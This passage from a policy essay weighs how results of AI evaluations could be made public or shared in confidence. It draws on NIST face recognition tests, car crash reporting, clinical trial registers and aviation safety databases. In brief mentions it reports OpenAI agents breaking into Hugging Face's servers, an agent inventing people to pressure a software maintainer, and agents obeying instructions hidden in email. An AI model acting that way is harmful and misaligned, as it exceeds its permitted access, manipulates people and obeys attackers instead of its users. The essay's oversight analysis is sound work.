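If the Commission does hold a document, it must refuse access where release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU's Court of Justice has read this exception fairly narrowly. In 2020, it let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report on another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy because the manufacturer hadn't shown specifically how release would harm it. The American court in *Seife* let the FDA keep parts of similar reports secret, but the company in that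 case had offered better evidence of harm.

It is uncertain whether AI companies will get the same treatment as drug companies. A company could argue that the confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the AI Act creates a presumption that everything it submits under the Act is confidential. But Article 78 also refers to existing EU and national law, which includes the access rules, so a requester can argue that the Commission still has to examine each document. No EU court seems to have decided this question.

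### What can a request do that a contract can't?

A FOIA request lets outsiders challenge secrecy that both the agency and the developer are happy with. A tenant normally can't enforce a publication clause in a contract between a housing agency and its supplier, but can sue under FOIA. Requests can also cover old records and the agreements themselves. Even a redacted copy of CAISI's memorandum with Anthropic might show whether the developer can veto reports.

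FOIA requests are slow, though. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that people made a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier. Even simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. By comparison, after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and two independent groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks, according to the Protect Democracy complaint. The independent groups examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's invitation.

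A contract can require the supplier to record failures, keep the logs and deliver them by a set date, which FOIA cannot do. The contract also affects whether later FOIA requests succeed. If it treats test results as non-confidential and allows the agency to publish them, the supplier will struggle to use Exemption 4. If the agency instead signs the supplier's standard promise to keep everything confidential, that promise may defeat a researcher's request years later, even if the official who signed it was thinking only of the source code.

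## What happened where publication was a condition of taking part?

Some older American programmes made publication a condition of entering a test, driving on public roads or running a medical trial. This avoided much of the arguing that comes with a records request, where the agency and the company may already have agreed on secrecy. Researchers got a lot of useful data this way, but much less where firms did their own counting or where nobody punished a missed deadline.

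### NIST's face recognition tests

Face recognition software scores how similar the faces in two photos are. NIST has published tests of such software since 2000, for most of that time under the name Face Recognition Vendor Test. A developer compiles its algorithm into a file that a computer can run but a person can't easily read, encrypts the file and sends it to NIST. Patrick Grother, who leads the tests, explains in AFCEA's *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers* that NIST runs the software on photos hidden from developers and everyone else.

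NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) rules out anonymous entries, and NIST publishes all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software. In return, NIST protects the software as proprietary, does not share it without permission, and uses it only for the test and for correcting errors in earlier runs. The developer gets no proprietary interest in the test data. ARIA's agreement also keeps the system secret while allowing results to be published, but it lets developers hide their names.

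Many developers have accepted these terms. In 2018, NIST tested 127 algorithms from 45 developers on identification, which means searching a database for a face. By 2022, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT?*, 105 developers had entered the identification test and 296 had entered the verification test, which checks whether two photos show the same person. A later verification table has 451 entries, one per developer, according to Neurotechnology, which sells such software. Good results are also useful advertising. In August 2026, the French company Idemia announced that it had come first in most of the identification scenarios, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026).

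#### The 2019 demographic study

In the programme's best-known study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested whether the software works equally well for everyone. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

The software declares a match when the similarity score reaches a set threshold. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the better-quality immigration photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East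 Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. False positives were also more common for women than for men.

A false negative may mean someone has to try again to unlock a phone, but a false positive in a police search could lead to an innocent person's arrest.

NIST's choice of metric was important. Most academic studies had held the false positive rate constant across groups and compared only false negatives, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. Real systems almost always use one threshold for everybody. Grother and colleagues point out that the academic method hides the differences in false positives, which turned out to be the largest.

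The study came with more than 1,200 pages of charts covering each algorithm, so readers could also argue about the findings using the same data. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), a defence of the industry by the technology think tank ITIF, argued that the most accurate algorithms had extremely small differences between groups, and that news outlets had misled people by generalising from the weaker ones. This is partly right. Most of the algorithms did show differences, but some identification algorithms had none that NIST could detect in their false positives. A police force uses one algorithm, so it needs the result for that algorithm rather than an average across all 189.

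#### What followed

In 2022 NIST proposed summarizing these differences by dividing the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups have 1, 1, 10 and 100 false matches per million comparisons, the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product, or about 5.6, and the algorithm scores about 18. An algorithm with the same error rate for every group would score 1.

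Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that scores on NIST's measure of how unequal false match rates are across groups ranged from slightly over 6 to over 300. It also describes an announcement in which one developer, Corsight AI, claimed leadership in reducing bias. Corsight said that its false match rate was equal for men and women across the Black and white test groups. Its score of 20.63 means that its rates were far from equal across all the groups, but Corsight's statement could still be true because it covered only the groups Corsight had chosen to mention. Anyone could check the claim against a table that NIST had designed and filled in itself.

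An international standard made the measure compulsory in 2024, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), but large differences remain. In the examples NIST gives there, one algorithm produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women, while another's rates were at most three times its rate for Eastern European women. The test database contained over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to pick a wrong one, but that can't explain a 200-fold difference.

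It is hard to say how much publication improved the technology. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) notes that NIST found a 20-fold improvement in search accuracy between 2014 and 2018. Developers were adopting deep neural networks in those years, and they would probably have done so even if their results had not been published. Publication did let buyers see which developers had improved.

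The programme is voluntary, and Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police at the time, did not submit its software for the 2019 study. The company said its product ran in the cloud and did not suit NIST's test. Developers also don't have to submit the product they sell, since NIST accepts any stable version that meets its specifications. A buyer therefore has to check that the tested version is the one on offer.

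But a developer can't easily hide bad attempts. In its main tests, NIST accepts a new submission from each developer only every four months, and its leaderboard includes a table of all algorithms as well as each developer's best. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, Meta could test 27 versions privately before a launch.

### The crash-reporting order

Unlike face recognition developers, who choose to be tested, companies with automated vehicles on American roads must report crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, first ordered them to do so in June 2021. The order covers cars that drive themselves, such as Waymo's robotaxis, and "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human must watch the road.

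The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its date of issue. A company has five days to report a serious crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Serious crashes include those involving a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving cars, a crash that leads to a tow also counts, and companies must report many smaller crashes monthly, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

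#### What companies may keep secret

The order lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its maker designed it for, and the written narrative of the crash. Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021) lists the same three fields for the original order.

NHTSA says it will publish everything else and "is providing no assurance to you to the contrary". It cites *Argus Leader*, in which the Supreme Court did not decide whether information given without such an assurance is protected. By refusing in advance, NHTSA made it much harder for a car company to claim later that the date or severity of a crash was a business secret.

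Companies have used the three exceptions very differently. Tesla has routinely withheld the narratives, including those for the first crashes of its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, while Waymo has generally left its narratives readable. Both companies were describing robotaxi crashes on public streets, so the subject matter doesn't explain the difference.

Suppose another car hits a robotaxi from behind. The fields other than the narrative give the place, the speeds and where the car was damaged, and a reader who saw only those would probably blame the other driver. The narrative might add that the robotaxi had braked hard for a plastic bag. Without readable narratives, a researcher can count a company's crashes and injuries but often can't work out the cause or sort the crashes by what the company's car did wrong, if anything.

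Consumer Reports (2026) argued in comments to NHTSA that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, count as confidential. That seems right for most narratives. A company that explained which part of its software had misread the bag might have a real secret to protect, but it could remove that explanation and leave the rest. The order already includes an instruction to keep confidentiality claims narrow.

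#### What the reports leave out

Even when the narratives are readable, researchers can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone, because the order doesn't require companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can divide its crashes by its miles and compare the result with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. For companies that don't publish comparable mileage, a rising number of crashes could mean a more dangerous car or just a bigger fleet.

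The reports also depend on what a company finds out. A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it from any source, including the news. But a company whose cars don't send it crash data may hear about few crashes. Consumer Reports gives the example of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set this up to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash when federal investigators called a month after it happened. A company that monitors its cars closely will therefore report more crashes than an equally dangerous competitor that doesn't.

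The 2025 amendment created another gap. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* reports that companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash that only led to a tow. Part of any fall in driver-assistance reports after June 2025 may therefore come from the new rule rather than from fewer crashes.

In 2026 NHTSA proposed extending the data collection for another three years. Consumer Reports supported this but asked that any company technically able to monitor its cars be required to identify and report their crashes.

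### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) instead required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often the system had disengaged. Under the rule, a disengagement meant that the technology had failed or that the test driver had needed to take over immediately for safety. Reporters used the figures to rank companies each year by miles per disengagement.

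The rankings were poor evidence of which car was safest, mainly because each company decided for itself when safety had required a takeover. In Apple's report for 2018, for example, its cars averaged a little over one mile per disengagement across the whole period. From July, Apple also counted "important" disengagements separately, and recorded only 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. The narrower definition increased the average distance between disengagements more than 1,000 times, though the cars had changed little or not at all.

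Companies also tested on different roads. A company that tested on quiet suburban streets would look better than one that tested in central San Francisco, even with the same software. The measure could reward unsafe testing too, because a test driver who waited longer before taking over would have fewer disengagements.

The reports also missed most of what the public came to care about. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, but California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* notes that the reporting rule doesn't apply to driving under deployment permits, which cover services open to the public. A company could therefore stop reporting disengagements for a service when that service began carrying paying passengers.

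The DMV proposed replacing disengagements with measures that include police notices of traffic violations. It adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The new reporting rules focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*). Some regulations took effect at once and others are being phased in (Autonomous Vehicle International), so companies may report under a mixture of old and new rules for a while.

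These measures should be harder to manipulate. A police officer writes a traffic notice, so the company can't decide what counts as one. A regulator can define hard braking as a particular rate of deceleration, which a car's sensors record whether or not anyone thinks the braking mattered. But readers will still need the mileage and some account of where the cars drove to interpret the numbers.

#### Waymo's permit answers

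California also holds much more detailed safety information from companies' permit applications. In October 2021 the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested its application to deploy driverless cars, including its answers to the department's follow-up questions, and invited the company to mark its trade secrets before release. Government Technology reports that major portions of the version the requester received were blacked out, including some of the DMV's own questions in full.

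The requester challenged the redactions, and Waymo sued the DMV on 21 January 2022 to stop it from releasing more. Waymo argued that the redacted passages revealed how its cars carry out basic driving tasks and interact with support staff, according to O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022). About a month later, a Sacramento court let Waymo keep the material secret, as Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets* reported.

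Some of the material may well have deserved protection, since a competitor could learn from a detailed account of how remote staff help a stuck car. It is much harder to justify treating a regulator's question as the company's trade secret, unless the question repeated something the company had said. The DMV had difficulty because it collected everything before sorting out confidentiality. NHTSA's order settles most confidentiality questions before a company files its first report.

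### Clinical trial results

A 2007 US federal law and a 2016 rule, which the law firm King & Spalding cites, require the sponsors of most drug and medical device trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post the results there. Results are usually due within one year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. Sponsors of products that the FDA hasn't yet approved can generally delay posting results by up to two more years.

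Sponsors have to post summary results, including a table of serious adverse events, but not each patient's data. The register also records the trial and its planned outcomes before the results are known. Outsiders can therefore list the trials whose results are missing, and notice when a sponsor reports a different outcome from the one it planned.

In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre counted how many clinical trials had reported their results as required. Of 4,209 trials due to report, 1,722 (41%) had done so on time and 2,686 (64%) had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because companies have staff for regulatory paperwork and need the FDA's goodwill for their next product.

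In 2026 the FDA found no submitted results for 29.6% of the trials it analysed, only a little better than the 36% in the *Lancet* study. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA did not disclose the period it had examined, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 2026 figure also doesn't show how many of the other 70.4% had results submitted on time. Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, warned that missing results could lead to "overrepresenting successes and underrepresenting failures".

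#### Penalties that nobody expects

By law, a sponsor that doesn't comply can be fined up to $10,000 and lose federal grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) puts the fine at up to $10,000 a day. The daily fine applies if the sponsor still hasn't complied 30 days after a formal notice. It would be small for a large drug company but noticeable for a university department.

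The FDA has hardly used these powers. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. It does not seem to have fined anyone, so a sponsor that ignored the deadline could reasonably have expected nothing to happen. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

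The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to do more. The FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Publishing the notices at least adds some embarrassment for those who receive them. In its 2026 reminders, the FDA again asked for voluntary compliance, though a spokesperson told RAPS that notices and fines could follow (*FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*).

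Thousands of trials have posted results that their sponsors might otherwise have withheld, so the law has not been a failure. But only about two in five trials reported on time, despite the legal duty and the threat of a fine.

### How much carries over to general-purpose AI?

Face recognition is unusually easy to score, because two photos either show the same person or don't. A chatbot's answer about eviction can be partly right, and ARIA's assessors often couldn't decide whether a reply had broken a rule. NIST's approach would work best for clearly defined AI failures, such as an agent obeying a malicious instruction hidden in an email. For broader qualities, such as whether a chatbot gives good advice, a single public ranking could be as misleading as miles per disengagement.

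Who does the measuring also matters. NIST applies one procedure to every algorithm, while California relied on each company's judgement. If an agency asked several chatbot suppliers to report their own "serious errors", the supplier that reported most carefully might look the worst.

The practice of keeping test material secret is harder to copy. NIST can keep its photos secret because developers send it their software, but the developer of a closed model can record every question the model is asked. An agency can fully copy the face recognition arrangement only for open-weight models. For closed models, it would need a secure copy of the model or a steady supply of new questions. Companies guard model weights much more closely than a face recognition library, and few would hand them over for a place on a leaderboard.

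Publishing results under company names should be the easiest practice to carry over to AI testbeds, provided that buyers pay attention to the results. A face recognition company enters NIST's test partly because a good rank helps it sell to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have hundreds of millions of other customers, so a ranking from a small public testbed would give them less reason to take part. A government could give them more reason by buying only from companies with published results. Without such a requirement, it should expect some companies to stay out, as Amazon did.

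A register like the one for clinical trials could work without agreement on how to score a chatbot. Before each evaluation began, an agency would record the model, the purpose and the planned measures. It would publish the entry once the model was on sale. Outsiders could then see which of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations had produced no public report. Delaying publication would protect a developer's release plans, much as the extra time for unapproved drugs protects a sponsor's.

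Penalties depend on legal authority that testing bodies such as NIST don't have. NHTSA can fine a car company because it regulates cars, and a trial sponsor can lose its grants because the government provides them. For AI, penalties would have to come from a regulator or from an agency paying for the system. The clinical trial record suggests that whoever can impose penalties has to do so occasionally, because sponsors soon learn whether deadlines are enforced.

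Incident reporting is also harder for AI because harmful answers are often less noticeable than crashes. A tenant who loses a home after bad advice may never connect the two, and bad advice doesn't result in a tow truck or police report. But a chatbot supplier usually has the whole conversation on its servers, whereas Ford had no crash data. Requiring suppliers to look for failures, as Consumer Reports wants for cars, may therefore suit chatbots better than requiring them to act only when someone complains.

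Even that duty would leave many near misses unreported. If a housing officer spots a wrong answer before it reaches the tenant, the officer may be the only person who knows about it, and may not volunteer it for a public report that names the office. Aviation collects such accounts in confidence.

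## When does sharing in confidence work better?

Ten cities piloting the same chatbot can find rare failures together that each would probably miss alone. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerously wrong eviction deadline once in every 10,000 sessions, and each pilot has 5,000 sessions. The chance that a given city's pilot contains at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or 39%. If the cities pool their 50,000 sessions, the chance is over 99%.

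| | One pilot (5,000 sessions) | Ten pilots pooled (50,000 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one | 39% | 99% |
| Chance of at least two | 9% | 96% |

The last row may matter most, because staff can dismiss one wrong answer as a fluke but will find it harder to dismiss two. If the cities never share their results, about six will never see the failure, three will see it once, and one will see it more than once.

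The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, that the chatbot fails at the same rate in every city, and that somebody notices each failure. Real pilots will break all three assumptions to some extent. One tenant may ask the same question five times, or the supplier may update the model halfway through. If only one of the ten systems has the fault, the chance of catching it stays at 39% even with pooling. If staff notice only one failure in five, the chance falls to 63% for the pool and about 10% for a single city, so pooling helps even more in relative terms.

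The cities could pool their data by giving them to a body that analyses them without releasing the raw records. Publishing everything would expose tenants, and staff might stop mentioning their own near misses. Aviation has used such bodies for decades, for much the same reason. *Safety Data Sharing*, a guide from the business aviation trade association NBAA, notes that many operators don't generate enough data to understand their own risks.

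### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. The crew told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

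The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. It received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the one to receive them, presumably because it could also punish the people who sent them. The union wanted NASA, the space agency, to hold the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

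NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 2,068,784 reports up to December 2023, including 106,087 in that year. Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter to clarify something, and they select some reports for a public database. NASA then removes the reporter's name and destroys the original. When it had collected 1.4 million reports, NASA said it had never revealed a reporter's identity.

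The FAA rewards reporting with limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot:

- broke the rule by accident, with no crime or crash involved and no sign of incompetence;
- has had no other violation in the past five years;
- sent NASA a report within 10 days.

By the end of 2023, NASA had issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many concern small, fixable hazards. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. Another led the FAA to correct a chart that differed from the one controllers used. NASA can't order repairs, so it depends on others to act.

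A housing officer who corrects the chatbot might likewise report the mistake to an outside body that promised not to name the office, but probably not to the manager who chose the chatbot. Destroying the names makes the promise easier to keep, because a public-records request can't then reveal them. But destroying the chatbot's log along with the officer's name would be a mistake. An aircraft pilot's report is mostly what the pilot remembers, whereas the log may be the only way to find out what the chatbot did.

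### The collision that pooled data did not prevent

Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. Airlines therefore also pool recordings from their aircraft, along with their own staff's safety reports, through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, removes identifying details and combines the data. Members can then use dashboards to compare themselves with everyone else.

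The National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes how ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. McCollum, in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, gives the programme much of the credit for the safety of American air travel. The article comes from MITRE, which has an interest in saying so, and the effect of pooling data is difficult to separate from that of better aircraft and training.

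Outsiders never see the airlines' recordings or the original staff reports. According to ASIAS, an executive board of government and industry representatives authorises the programme's analyses. Even the NTSB, which investigates crashes for the government, received only high-level summaries of the pilots' and controllers' confidential reports.

The NTSB needed them because an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet had collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people on board. After the crash, ASIAS analysts looked at 944,179 commercial flights to and from the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these were probably safe, since pilots who can see each other may fly fairly close. But in 85 cases, about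 two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

ASIAS had access to the radar data behind this count but had not been monitoring them. It had identified some risk from helicopters a little farther from the airport. Closer to the airport, its airline data were weak because collision-avoidance systems suppress their most urgent warnings at low altitude, and about half of the airliners didn't record the milder ones. PSA, unlike the Army, was a member of ASIAS, but it couldn't see the radar measures, and the data it could see arrived three to six months late.

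The public had much less information. NASA's open database held 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport, going back to 1988. In one from April 2024, a pilot suggested keeping landing aircraft farther from the helicopters that flew along the river. The FAA also had a database of near collisions, but it was public only until 2021.

The NTSB blamed both limited access to the data and limited use of them. The FAA's air traffic organisation could see most of the data and still missed the danger, and it had rejected its own controllers' proposals to move the helicopter route. A public count would not have forced the FAA to act, but an airline, a journalist or a graduate student could have asked about it.

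The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters and their locations. Pilots' reports could stay confidential. Chatbot pilot projects that pool their data could divide it in the same way, keeping tenants' conversations private but publishing the number of sessions, the number of failures of each type and, ideally, the names of the systems.

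The investigation found that confidential sharing can also alert operators to problems they don't know about. Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. An AI supplier might likewise never hear that a city's staff were routinely correcting its chatbot unless somebody had the job of telling it.

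### Recordings that researchers can use

The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), a publicly funded study of American drivers, shows that researchers can make heavy use of sensitive recordings without anyone publishing them. The program put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,400 volunteers. Virginia Tech's *Transportation institute will share massive trove of driver research data* (2015) reports that the recordings ran from October 2010 to December 2013 in six US cities. The National Operations Center of Excellence's *Overview* lists about 35 million miles, 5.4 million trips, 1,541 crashes, 2,705 near-crashes and more than a million hours of video.

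The near-crashes are especially valuable, because police reports rarely include them. But the recordings also show drivers' faces and the routes to their homes and their children's schools. The Transportation Research Board (TRB), which oversees access, therefore offers four kinds of licence. TRB's *How do I get access to the Safety Data?* describes them, and the last column of the table below lists what each might cover in a chatbot pilot.

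| SHRP 2 licence | What the researcher can do | Chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Website data | Use the summary data shown on the project's website | Failure counts, and scripted test sessions |
| Export without identifying data | Take a reduced dataset back to a university or company | Error types, dates and software versions |
| Secure enclave | Study faces and locations in a controlled room, and take out only non-identifying data | Tenants' real conversations |
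| Algorithm run inside the database | Send in a program and receive its output | Automated searches for a known fault |

Researchers first take about an hour of online training in research ethics and pass a quiz. To get a licence, they normally also need approval from an ethics board, a signature from their institution and a data security plan. They may not copy the original data or share them with unauthorised people, and they usually have to return or destroy them two years after the project ends. Using the website is free, but researchers pay for staff time if they request a custom dataset or visit the enclave.

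Many researchers accepted these conditions. TRB counted 121 active and completed licences by 27 April 2016, with another 20 pending. US universities and their partners held 72% of the licences, private firms other than carmakers 13%, and carmakers and their partners 5%. Two years after the data opened for reuse, there were 174 active licences and 20 to 30 requests a month, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Examples of ITS/FOT data storage and access being utilized successfully* (2024).

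Researchers have used the recordings to study left-turn lanes, rural bends, bad weather and tired drivers. In a 2016 paper, Thomas Dingus and colleagues found driver error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in almost 90% of the crashes they analysed. The recordings have also stayed useful for longer than chatbot logs probably will. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (2025) used them to describe ordinary driving for engineers who design vehicle systems, more than a decade after the last recording.

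The controls needed some revision. For a time, researchers could not use the website to view road video and sensor data from crashes. Before restoring this feature, TRB rewrote the terms of service to make clear that users could lose access for mass copying, or "data scraping".

The project made two early decisions that a chatbot pilot could copy. It asked drivers to consent to research when they enrolled, so it didn't have to track down thousands of people afterwards. And the US Department of Transportation kept paying Virginia Tech to store the data and serve researchers after the recording stopped. UDRIVE, a European driving study that ran from 2012 to 2017, had no lasting central holder for its data. Its former partners jointly paid to keep the data available until the end of 2020, and several have since kept their own full or partial copies. An outsider can get access by joining a research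 project with one of them, but that is much harder for someone who wants to check the partners' work.

### The drone test sites

Confidentiality achieves little if nobody analyses the data. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to set up test sites where companies and public bodies could try out drones, and there were eventually seven. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 15,000 test flights between 2015 and 2018. The sites entered details of each flight in an FAA system, including its length, any accident, and whether the operator had lost contact with the drone.

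The FAA had said it would analyse these data for trends by September 2016 and share the results. Three years later it still had no plan to do so, and had used the sites' data directly in only a few cases. The GAO thought the FAA could have broken down the records of accidents and lost contact by time of day and type of drone, to see which conditions or models were riskier. The FAA already had the data for this fairly basic analysis.

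The FAA also published little about what the sites were learning. Each year its staff compiled a "Fact Book" linking the research to the agency's plans for allowing more drone flights, but only FAA staff could read it. Officials worried that it contained information the sites' users might consider proprietary, and they didn't want to appear to advertise the sites. Some users also didn't want the FAA to name them.

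Of the 18 users the GAO interviewed, 13 thought there was too little public information about the research, and 11 wanted more of it on the FAA's website and in its planning documents. They were asking for information about the programme, not for their rivals' flight records, but the FAA had withheld both. The GAO judged that the FAA could describe the research without revealing anyone's secrets. The FAA agreed to share more but said the Fact Book itself had to stay private.

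The FAA also pointed out that it couldn't make the sites hand over private customers' data beyond what their flight permits and agreements required, so the delivered-data trap affected the drone programme too. A testbed that wants to pool its customers' failure data has to write that into its agreements before the first test.

The drone programme protected companies' secrets, but companies learned little from one another's accidents. It lacked most of what made confidential sharing useful elsewhere. NASA's analysts have to read every report, and SHRP 2 has staff whose job is to help outsiders use the recordings.

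### Sending the question to the data

A supplier that hands over a copy of its logs has to trust the recipient indefinitely. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, by Trask and Strahm, argues that most organisations don't share data at all because they can't control who uses a copy or passes it on once they have handed it over. Andrew Trask founded OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software to avoid this problem. The essay is mainly about data for training AI, but the point applies equally to failure logs.

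With remote analysis, the data stay where they are and the researcher sends a program to them. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often ten cities' chatbots gave tenants too short an eviction deadline. The process could work like this:

1. Each city publishes a small set of invented conversations in the same format as the real ones.
2. The researcher writes a program that finds wrong deadlines, and tests it on the invented conversations.
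3. Each city checks that the program does only what the researcher says it does.
4. The city runs it on the real conversations, on its own computers.
5. Someone checks that the output identifies no tenant, and the city releases it.

The researcher might receive ten pairs of numbers, such as "3 wrong deadlines in 5,000 sessions", and could add them up without reading any conversations. SHRP 2's fourth licence already allows something similar, so this doesn't require new technology.

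Even simple totals can leak information, though. If one query counts the tenants who mentioned rent arrears, and another counts the same group without the night-shift nurse, the difference shows whether the nurse mentioned them. The cities could refuse to release very small numbers, limit how many related questions a researcher may ask, or add a little random noise to each answer. Noise is a drawback when the data is pooled to study rare failures, because it makes them harder to count.

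Other tools work even when nobody trusts the computer's owner. A hardware enclave is a sealed part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's operator see inside. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. Trask and Strahm say these technologies add about as much overhead as the encryption on ordinary websites. That may be true of enclaves, but homomorphic encryption is usually many times slower than ordinary computing, so it suits a simple count better than a large language model.

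On 27 March 2026, CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined to research how to test AI systems when the data, the model or the test questions have to stay confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they plan to use PySyft, OpenMined's software for remote analysis, and to feed what they learn into voluntary standards. If this works, a developer could have its model tested without seeing the held-out questions, and the tester would never hold the model.

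The agreement's results are harder to assess because the announcement contains aims but no findings, and no named developer, dataset or deadline. It is unclear whether the work has yet produced a test that anyone has used on a real model. It is also unclear from the announcement whether outside researchers could submit their own questions or only CAISI could.

Remote analysis is also limited, even with better software, because researchers can count only the failures they thought to look for. A program that searched UK AISI's logs for leaked passwords would not have discovered that an agent had invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer. Somebody had to read the transcripts to find that. An AI tool could read them inside the enclave and describe anything odd, but a person would then have to check that its descriptions didn't reveal protected information. A pool therefore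 needs to let at least a few researchers read transcripts inside the enclave.

### Who chooses the researchers?

Whoever controls access can choose friendly researchers and may be able to stop others from publishing. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed the access programmes of six AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It found that the developers controlled who got access, which let them favour research that matched their priorities or threatened their business less, and that selection was sometimes too opaque or too poorly resourced to inspire trust. It recommended that policymakers create a programme in which an independent body decides who gets access.

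A public agency can also restrict access to safety data. The official who bought the housing chatbot may be as reluctant as its supplier to give access to a researcher who suspects the chatbot misleads tenants. A board that includes the data's owners, like the one that runs ASIAS, can have the same weakness even when its members act in good faith, because they will naturally choose the questions that interest them.

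Several rules can reduce this problem, and existing programmes already follow some of them.

The people who decide on requests for data should not have a stake in the results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a committee to review requests for its brain injury research data. NIH (2026) says reviews generally take 15 to 20 business days. A published timetable is useful because reviewers can block an awkward request by never answering it.

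The committee should ask whether applicants are competent, have ethical approval and can keep the data safe, not whether their conclusions are likely to be welcome. SHRP 2's training and paperwork come fairly close to this, since they test how a researcher will handle the data. A supplier's competitors might pass the same checks, so a committee could reasonably limit what they see of the supplier's design, but it should let them see the failure counts.

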